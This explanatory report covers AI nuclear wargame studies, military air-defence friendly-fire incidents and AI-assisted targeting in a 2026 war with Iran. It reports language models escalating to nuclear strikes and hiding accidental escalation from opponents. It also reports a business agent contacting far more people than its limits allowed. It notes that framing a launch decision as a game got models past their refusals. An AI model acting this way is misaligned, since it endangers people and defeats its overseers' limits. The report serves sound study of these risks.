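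Developers have since replaced all these models, and researchers now run longer games. The most widely reported of these games is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London.

### Payne's nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

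On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously, so neither could wait to see what the other did. They chose from 30 actions described in words, each of which had a number that the models could not see:

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
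| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return to positions held before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 175 | Move nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Limited nuclear strike |
| 725 | Several nuclear strikes and a threat of more |
| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities |
| 950 | Final warning before a strategic strike |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a five-point lead won the game. But threats at 850 and 950 counted as only 350 until someone had used a nuclear weapon.

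Payne also included accidents. Each action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling the opponent, but none did, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear-level moves. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return to its original positions.

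The rules help explain this. Under Payne's scoring, a country that made a concession would usually have lost territory, and a country gained nothing by ending the war early. The scoring of threats also gave a country a reason to use a nuclear weapon first, because its later threats then counted for more. The models could not see these formulas, but they could see how each turn changed the territorial balance.

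### What changed with a deadline

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after at most 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point won. The table's win counts leave out games between copies of the same model.

| | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
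| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

With a deadline, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%, and the median of the most severe action it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900. It typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, but reached threats against cities or a final warning when there was one.

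The other two models' average actions hardly changed, so the results don't show that deadlines make language models in general more aggressive. GPT-5.2 was much more restrained than the other two in open-ended games, but with a deadline it became about as aggressive as they already were. Someone who tested the models only in open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 the safest of the three.

A deadline in these games limited the number of turns. Unlike the limits in experiments on people under time pressure, it did not give the models less time to think, and they went through the same steps on the last turn as on the first. But the opponent could not respond to a move on the last turn. In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

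Under the rules, that was sensible play, because restraint meant certain defeat and nothing counted after the game ended. A real government would still face its opponent's remaining weapons. The closest real equivalent is a leader who believes that defeat is imminent and that nothing that follows could be worse than losing.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the rest of the story. The wording of some scenarios strongly encouraged attack. In one, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" because defeat would destroy the country's political system. The open-ended scenarios concerned alliances and declining influence.

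The fairest comparison is a scenario about mining rights, which had a 15-turn deadline but no threat of destruction. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 in one of these games and 725 in the other, compared with peaks of 125 to 450 in open-ended games against other models. This suggests that the deadline mattered even without talk of national survival, although the prompt also said the winner would take everything.

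The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a deadline, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time if deadlines made no difference. Its opponents also differed, with three of the four open-ended games against Claude, the overall winner, and five of the eight games with a deadline against Gemini, which won least often. Against Claude alone, however, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline.

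### Accidents and false warnings

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) twice, both times because the accident mechanism raised its choice, once from 950 and once from 725. Gemini was the only model to choose 1,000 itself, which it did once.

A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises this part of the design. Accidents could make an action more severe but never less, and Payne's figures for how far the models escalated include the accidental moves. Both of GPT-5.2's accidents ended the game, so nobody could see whether it would have tried to limit the damage.

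The criticism weakens the headlines more than it weakens the finding about deadlines. Payne lists GPT-5.2's peaks by scenario, and replacing the two caused by accidents with the actions the model chose lowers the median peak from 900 to about 790, still well above the level of a limited nuclear strike.

One scenario tested something close to launch on warning. According to the prompt, the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack and whoever struck first would probably survive. But the briefing on the opponent rated some of the intelligence as only moderately reliable. In a game against Gemini, Claude cited this rating, wrote that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was meant to prevent, and opened by returning to its original positions. Claude eventually won. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn.

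The scenario resembles Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Two games cannot show which model would be better at recognising a false alarm, especially as no game included a warning that was certainly true. The historical record of nuclear alarms also lacks such a warning.

Claude did not go beyond 850 in any game. Nobody had given it this limit, and Payne believes it came from Claude's own strategic reasoning. A military could not safely rely on this limit because, unlike a ship's written doctrine, it is visible only in the model's behaviour and might disappear with a software update.

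### Giving models written guidance

A written instruction might restrain a model more dependably. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* with a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game. They ran each version ten times with a small model, Mistral-7B. Action scores ranged from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score per country was 6.37 with the original instructions.

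Elbaum and Panter then added fewer than 50 words to the instructions:

| Addition | Change in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Principles of escalation, such as the risk that an enemy will misread a new weapon | 8% lower |
| An instruction to write down a strategy for balancing goals and risks before acting | 28% lower |
| An instruction to write down ways to de-escalate before acting | 57% lower |

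General principles made little difference. Making the model work through a particular question before it chose, somewhat like a medical checklist, helped much more. With the last instruction, the model stopped using nuclear weapons altogether, though it had rarely used them before (0.08 nuclear actions per country per game).

None of these additions was a codified rule with a threshold, such as a ban on using force unless the enemy had fired first. They were instructions about what to consider, and they left the model almost complete discretion. The experiment also measured only escalation, so a country that surrendered at once would have scored very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether countries achieved their goals.

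*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a civilian study, gives more direct evidence about explicit limits. It describes an AI agent that contacted people on behalf of a small business, where only 14 people were eligible. When a vague statement of purpose replaced the written limits, and the model, data and pressure to get results stayed the same, the agent contacted as many as 220 people. In one version, it ignored the limit on which kinds of people to contact but kept the requirement for consent. The paper attributes this to the firm's records and not to the model, which implies that a rule tested in one organisation might fail in another. The agent also faced no enemy trying to exploit its limits.

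Models may also take doctrine into account without being told to. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 written scenarios. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The researchers did not remove or reverse the policy, so they could not tell whether it changed the advice or only supplied a reason for it.

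The choice of model may matter as much as the instructions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) scored models' choices of targets against principles from the law of armed conflict. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

A model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. A firmer safeguard would put the limit in the software that carries out the model's choices, so that a forbidden action would fail whatever the model decided. Payne's program could already replace a model's action with a more severe one. A designer could use the same mechanism to replace a forbidden action with a milder one, if someone had defined in advance which actions to forbid.

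### How much the game decides

Instructions can also cause escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a game in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players could write their own moves rather than choose from a list. In the first version, they set their own goals and avoided war. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

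League and Dawson suspect that the goal caused the escalation, whereas Panda and Reddie blame the models' training. Books and articles on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Both explanations may be partly right. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed both the goals and the format of the moves from Payne's game, so they cannot tell which change mattered. They propose running a single version of one model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the move format separately.

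The pattern was even more extreme in *Age of LLM* (2026) because, under its rules, a nuclear launch ended the match and the opponent received no warning. All 46 matches decided by nuclear weapons ended with a single launch by the winner. These results are weak evidence of whether the models would have retaliated, because the losers never had the chance.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same final decision in a fictional conflict and varied only the language of the prompt. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The study also found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A game can therefore make a model look more willing to use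 nuclear weapons than it would be if asked directly. A user could also get around the refusal by calling a real crisis a game.

Jensen and colleagues' much larger test found less nuclear escalation than Payne's. They collected about 380,000 answers, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of escalation questions. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In Jensen and colleagues' test, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised its rate of nuclear threats and use by only 4.2 percentage points. However, each question was separate, so the test did not measure how models respond after losing ground for ten turns.

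Models in the same test often answered the same question differently, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to apply a rule consistently. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Elbaum and Panter found that reducing the randomness of Mistral's output made its behaviour more predictable and almost halved its escalation score. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model in Jensen and colleagues' test of escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

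These findings apply to particular model versions, which developers replace within months. A military that wanted to use a model in a crisis would have to repeat the tests after every update, with the same instructions, deadlines and available actions that it would have in service.

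## Air-defence engagements that went wrong

Air-defence crews have had to make fast decisions with live weapons and equipment that did not always work. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft or fails to stop a missile, investigators can often reconstruct the last minutes from recordings and interviews. Their reports can explain how a rule, a machine and a person combined to cause one failure, but not how often such failures happen, because nobody opens an inquiry when a crew correctly holds its fire.

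The weapons-control order and the mode of the equipment govern what a crew does about an aircraft it cannot identify. Under "weapons free", the crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Crews made several of the worst mistakes when firing in self-defence, which even this strictest order allows. Manual and semi-automatic modes keep the operator in the loop, while automatic mode leaves the operator on the loop.

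### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the American frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf, where Iraq and Iran were attacking shipping as part of their war. An Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the ship, and 37 sailors died. The Stark never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, which the US Navy (2018) released with nearly all of its opinions and recommendations blacked out. It shows that the crew had about 11 minutes between detecting the fighter on the ship's own radar, at 20:58, and the first impact. At 21:03, with the fighter 43 nautical miles (80 km) away, a radar operator asked to send the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer, in charge of the combat information centre, answered "No, wait". Two minutes later, the fighter turned towards the ship,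 but nobody in the centre noticed until 21:07, when it launched the first missile. The crew sent its first warning at 21:08, with the wrong wording, and the first missile struck at 21:09.

The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun designed for such an attack, stayed in stand-by mode throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet, and the weapons control officer's seat was empty until the executive officer, the captain's deputy, sat there while waiting to discuss paperwork. The captain gave a different account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, he said he had kept the gun in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic.

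Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that Sharp believed the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. But the gun had an intermittent fault, and the crew had not test-fired it for eight weeks. The missiles also came from near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, according to an article from the US Naval Institute, an independent professional association.

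The rules of engagement did not cause the Stark's delay. They included the statement "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack" and set out a series of steps for captains, starting with a request for identity. Three days before the Stark was attacked, the destroyer USS Coontz had met an Iraqi Mirage in the same waters. When the aircraft came within 39 miles, the Coontz asked it to identify itself, turned side-on so that it could aim its weapons, put a missile on the launcher and armed its decoys. The Mirage never turned towards the ship. The episode shows that a crew could respond quickly under the Navy's rules. It does not prove that the Stark could have deterred its attacker, because the pilot who met the Coontz may not have intended to attack.

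The crew's expectations explain more, because Iraqi aircraft flew past American ships every day and Iraq was almost an ally. Briefings had warned of a mistaken attack, but the US Naval Institute's article argues that commanders also feared the embarrassment of shooting down a friendly aircraft. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that the captain would have been derelict to put the gun in automatic mode, because friendly aircraft were so common there.

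False alarms may also have contributed. An operator had switched off the sound that warned of an incoming missile because, he later said, it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. Nobody saw a warning on the screen, and it is unclear whether the equipment produced one. If it did, earlier false alarms were part of the reason it was missed.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

After the attack on the Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the revision "clarified" captains' authority to act against hostile intent and emphasised that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The old rules had said much the same. Many accounts describe the change as a loosening, but the government has withheld most of the new text, and the public record supports only a change of emphasis. It is unclear whether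 the substance changed too.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes after it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. Rear Admiral William Fogarty conducted the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which is accompanied by comments from Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

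The recordings from the ship's Aegis air-defence system contradict much of what Rogers heard:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A civilian code, 6760, throughout | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet at impact | A descent in the last half-minute |
| Type of aircraft | None, because Aegis could not identify types | F-14 |

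The military code came from a separate readout. Aircraft transponders answer radio interrogations with a code, and civilian and military aircraft use different kinds of code. An operator selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker on the screen followed the aircraft, but the area from which the readout accepted replies stayed over the airport, because the operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and the military reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and the airliner kept that label.

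The sailor who kept calling out a falling altitude had a display that would have shown it rising, and no equipment fault explains the error. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have been calling out the range, which was falling, and others might have heard it as altitude. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the display in front of him.

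This is close to the opposite of automation bias. The crew trusted one another over the computer when the computer's data was correct, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on that data. But the equipment made the mistake easier, because the readout did not follow its target automatically and the large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude.

The recordings rule out the claim, made in some later accounts, that Aegis itself identified the airliner as an F-14. Other accounts blame a reused track number. The airliner briefly had the number 4474 before the ships settled on 4131, and about two minutes before the launch an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds. By then that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner had been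 flying at about 380, so some confusion between the two is possible. However, the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet, and the ship reported its target at 7,800. Fogarty found no sign that the airliner had shared a track number with another aircraft. He traced at least one sailor's memory of 7,800 feet to the wreckage, which fell through that height 33 seconds after the airliner was hit.

Several members of the crew remembered a similar altitude. The recordings showed that the aircraft had not dived, but without them the inquiry would have had largely consistent testimony that it had.

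The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, arguing that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, the default classification did more harm than the wrong code, because it meant treating the airliner as hostile until there was evidence that it was harmless.

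Iran Air Flight 655 had little chance to answer the warnings from the Vincennes. The ship sent them repeatedly on the military and civilian distress frequencies, and the crew took the silence as a sign that the aircraft was hostile. The pilot was climbing away from an airport and talking to controllers, so he was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Even if he had heard the warnings, he might not have known which aircraft they meant. An enemy would have stayed silent too, so the lack of an answer was weak evidence.

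Rogers asked his superior to approve the attack. The commander agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first. This approval was not an independent check, because the commander had no usable live data link and had to rely on the mistaken reports from the Vincennes without being able to verify them.

Better information was available nearby. Aboard USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims, and their captain judged it no threat. On the Vincennes, an officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had planned to engage at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. The extra time did not help because none of this information changed his assessment, and the last reports were worse than the earlier ones.

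Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly and recommended leaving them unchanged. He proposed changes to equipment, warnings and training. He said the Navy should consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the code readout follow the selected aircraft. He also said radio warnings should include the aircraft's transponder code, so that pilots would know which aircraft was being called.

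The armed forces were investigating themselves, and the public version of their report left out that the Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters when it fired. Crowe acknowledged this on television in 1992.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 days. Patriot's assigned task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot had no general role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

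A Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the aircraft met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot system's computer classified objects partly by their flight path, and its criteria covered the many different missiles available around the world. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as it began its descent, and the battery's display showed a missile coming straight towards the Patriot crew.

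The system then interrogated the aircraft for an identification signal and received none. British investigators concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply that the cockpit instruments did not reveal. The two airmen could have followed a procedure for flying without a working transponder, but they didn't know they needed it. The battery also could not use a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain and left the crew with little knowledge of other air traffic.

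The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in accordance with the rules. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of the threat from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. The British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They recommended closer coordination over the use of airspace and research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed their inquiry added a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The British government was putting the recommendations into effect when it published the summary.

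US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both findings are compatible with the British evidence, but the British report also lists the Patriot's criteria, rules and training as contributory factors. A rule that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility will sometimes classify a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder as hostile, and this will happen more often when more friendly aircraft are flying.

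On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his carrier in an F/A-18. Two batteries had mistaken his jet for an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the summary took more than 20 months to appear.

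Scharre gives a fuller account in *Army of None*. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on stand-by to prevent another accident. When a false missile track appeared, possibly because nearby radars were interfering with each other, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. On this account, the Army had added a human safeguard but left the automatic mode unchanged, and an order that sounded preparatory removed the safeguard. The official summary is too brief to confirm the details.

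The two batteries' agreement was also little protection if the same interference affected both radars.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in the 30 days of fighting, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this. It also found that the main encrypted identification system had performed very poorly. Exercises had revealed this weakness many times before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

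### Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, Iran was expecting retaliation for the ballistic missiles it had fired a few hours earlier at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defences were on high alert, but its airspace was still open to civilian flights. Minutes after Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran, a mobile Tor missile unit shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

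In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's aircraft accident investigators found that the unit had recently moved and that its crew had failed to realign the system with north. Every bearing on the display was therefore wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport, to the south-east of the unit, appeared to be approaching from the south-west.

The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Under the procedure, an operator who could not get approval was not supposed to fire. The operator launched a missile anyway, roughly 45 seconds after the target was detected, and a second about 30 seconds later. A senior Iranian commander told reporters that the operator had only 10 seconds to decide.

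In this case the written rule would have prevented the deaths, but it relied on an operator who believed a cruise missile was coming to hold fire because the radio was silent. Iran could have enforced the rule with a lock that only the command centre could release, but an enemy could then have disarmed the unit by jamming its communications. Correcting the alignment would have been a simpler safeguard, as would closing the airspace, which would have kept the airliner off the operator's display.

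Most of the evidence comes from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles. A forensic team from Canada, which lost 55 citizens, found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. It criticised Iran for concentrating on the operator and not adequately explaining senior officials' decisions, including leaving the airspace open. Canada also started the Safer Skies initiative, which encourages governments and airlines to share warnings about flying near conflicts.

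### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Despite decades of improvements to Aegis, the Aegis-equipped cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 on 22 December 2024. The cruiser was escorting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthis had been attacking ships. The aircraft belonged to the Truman's air wing. Both aviators ejected safely, according to a US Central Command statement in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

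TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* describes the summary findings that the Navy released in December 2025, along with investigations of other accidents on the same deployment. The cruiser had been defending the group against Houthi missiles and drones, and its crew mistook jets returning to the carrier for more missiles. It also fired at a second F/A-18 and missed.

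The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. He had lost track of the wider situation, and his team in the combat information centre could not help him recover it. The Navy also blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for the duty of subordinates to challenge a mistake.

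Rogers had faced a similar problem in 1988, when an officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial and got only a raised hand in response. The Navy judged the 1988 decision reasonable given the information that had reached the captain, but it judged the 2024 decision against everything the captain could have known. The two verdicts therefore reflect the standards applied as much as the captains' decisions.

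### Comparing the causes

Most of these failures had several causes. The table lists the main ones that investigators or later accounts identified.

| Case | Too slow | Bad rule | Rule ignored | Bad data | Crew and machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Yes | No | Partly, as warnings were late and wrongly worded | Unclear | Left the automatic gun on stand-by |
| Vincennes | No | Arguably, as the default was "assumed hostile" | No, according to the Navy | Wrong code and false altitude reports | Overlooked correct computer data |
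| Tornado | No | Yes, missile criteria too broad | No | No transponder reply | Deferred to the machine |
| F/A-18, 2003 | No | Unclear | Yes | Jet classified as a missile | Made launchers ready in automatic mode, in Scharre's account |
| Flight 752 | No | No | Yes, fired without approval | Bearings wrong by 107 degrees | Trusted a misaligned display |
| Gettysburg | No | Unclear | Unclear | Jets mistaken for missiles | Captain misjudged the picture and the crew did not correct him |

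Only the Stark's crew acted too slowly, but this doesn't mean armed forces usually fire too readily. Shooting down an airliner or friendly jet almost always leads to an inquiry. When an enemy missile gets through in wartime, people may regard it as the enemy's success, and any inquiry may remain secret.

The cases also give little support to a general preference for people or machines, since the Tornado's destruction is a reason to doubt the computer and the Vincennes's mistake is a reason to consult it. In both cases, the crew needed a quick way to check the classification against other evidence, such as the aircraft's altitude or the codes friendly aircraft were using.

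A person decided to fire in at least four of the five mistaken launches. The Gulf War offers a clearer example of a machine firing by itself. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi missile flew towards the battleship USS Missouri, which released a cloud of metal strips as a decoy. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the decoy. A few of its rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. The crew of a British destroyer, HMS Gloucester, shot down the missile.

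### Counting the successes

Automatic defences have also saved ships and soldiers. On 30 January 2024, the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship, after other defences had failed to stop it. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about five or six seconds.

Patriot's failures in 2003 can be weighed against its successes. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Crews did not fire at another six because their predicted impact points did not justify it, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The board did not say how many times the system fired automatically, so the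 record shows how the crews and the system performed together.

Patriot's error rate depends on what the mistakes are divided by. It engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its targets were friendly. That figure matters most to someone deciding how far to trust a launch. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 coalition flights, which matters most to a pilot deciding whether to fly. The board also estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate about one in a million observations or lower. An engineer testing the classification software would need this last figure.

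The third figure is also why ordinary testing might not have revealed the problem. A system that wrongly engages one friendly aircraft in a million observations could pass thousands of trials without a mistake and still shoot down two friendly aircraft in a month of war.

These figures do not count the missiles that a more cautious system would have missed. Narrower criteria would probably have saved the Tornado, and the British investigators had good reason to want them, since Iraq had only some of the missiles that the software was designed to recognise. But no report can show how narrower criteria would have performed against an unfamiliar missile. The Iraqi ballistic missiles were also relatively slow and, unlike earlier ones, did not break up in flight. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and hostile aircraft attacking at the same time. Operators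 would then have less time to intervene when the need to do so was greater.

Exercises could supply some of the missing numbers. After the Vincennes disaster, Fogarty suggested that some of the target drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, with civilian codes, close to the simulated attackers. The Navy could then count how often crews shot at a simulated airliner and how often they let a missile through.

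## AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

An air-defence crew has only seconds to react because a missile may already be on its way. Armed forces now also use AI to speed up the planning of bombing, where staff usually have longer and their own side chooses the date. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, AI helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and one of the buildings they hit was a primary school.

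### How the software saves time

A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or filters options for a person who formally decides. The main American one for targeting is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It fuses more than 150 data inputs into one picture, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. It then nominates and ranks possible targets, helps staff work out which munitions and how much fuel a strike would need, and passes the targets up for approval. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents during this process.

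Some of the time saved used to go to clerical work. According to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Ending those manual transfers doesn't have to reduce the time anyone spends judging a target.

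Kahn and colleagues cite Emelia Probasco's 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It reported that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure efficiency and do not show how often the software contributes to a wrong strike in war.

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI tools had cut some tasks in the Iran campaign from hours or days to seconds. He added that people would always make the final decision to shoot, according to an article excerpted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

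On the first day, US forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average. Staff had prepared the target list beforehand and many people shared the work, so officers may have had more than 86 seconds to consider each target. The strike rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the reviews were too short.

It also cannot show whether the strikes achieved their purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

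### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and estimates the total at 157 to 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some reports, citing Iranian state media, say 168 children and 14 teachers died. Bloomberg's investigation found that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, but the Associated Press could not verify the number of missiles.

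The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but a fence and a separate school entrance in 2016, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2018 the grounds had a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility when staff loaded it into Maven, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

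The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Central Command opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). A general from outside the command submitted a first version of the report in April, but Central Command has kept it, lawmakers told Cohen (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). An official blamed the delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said the report will come out at an appropriate time, and President Trump has said nobody may ever be able to explain what happened. In late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings. After a mistaken strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

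The armed forces normally have analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence after a significant strike. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered this review, which might have provided independent evidence. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace it.

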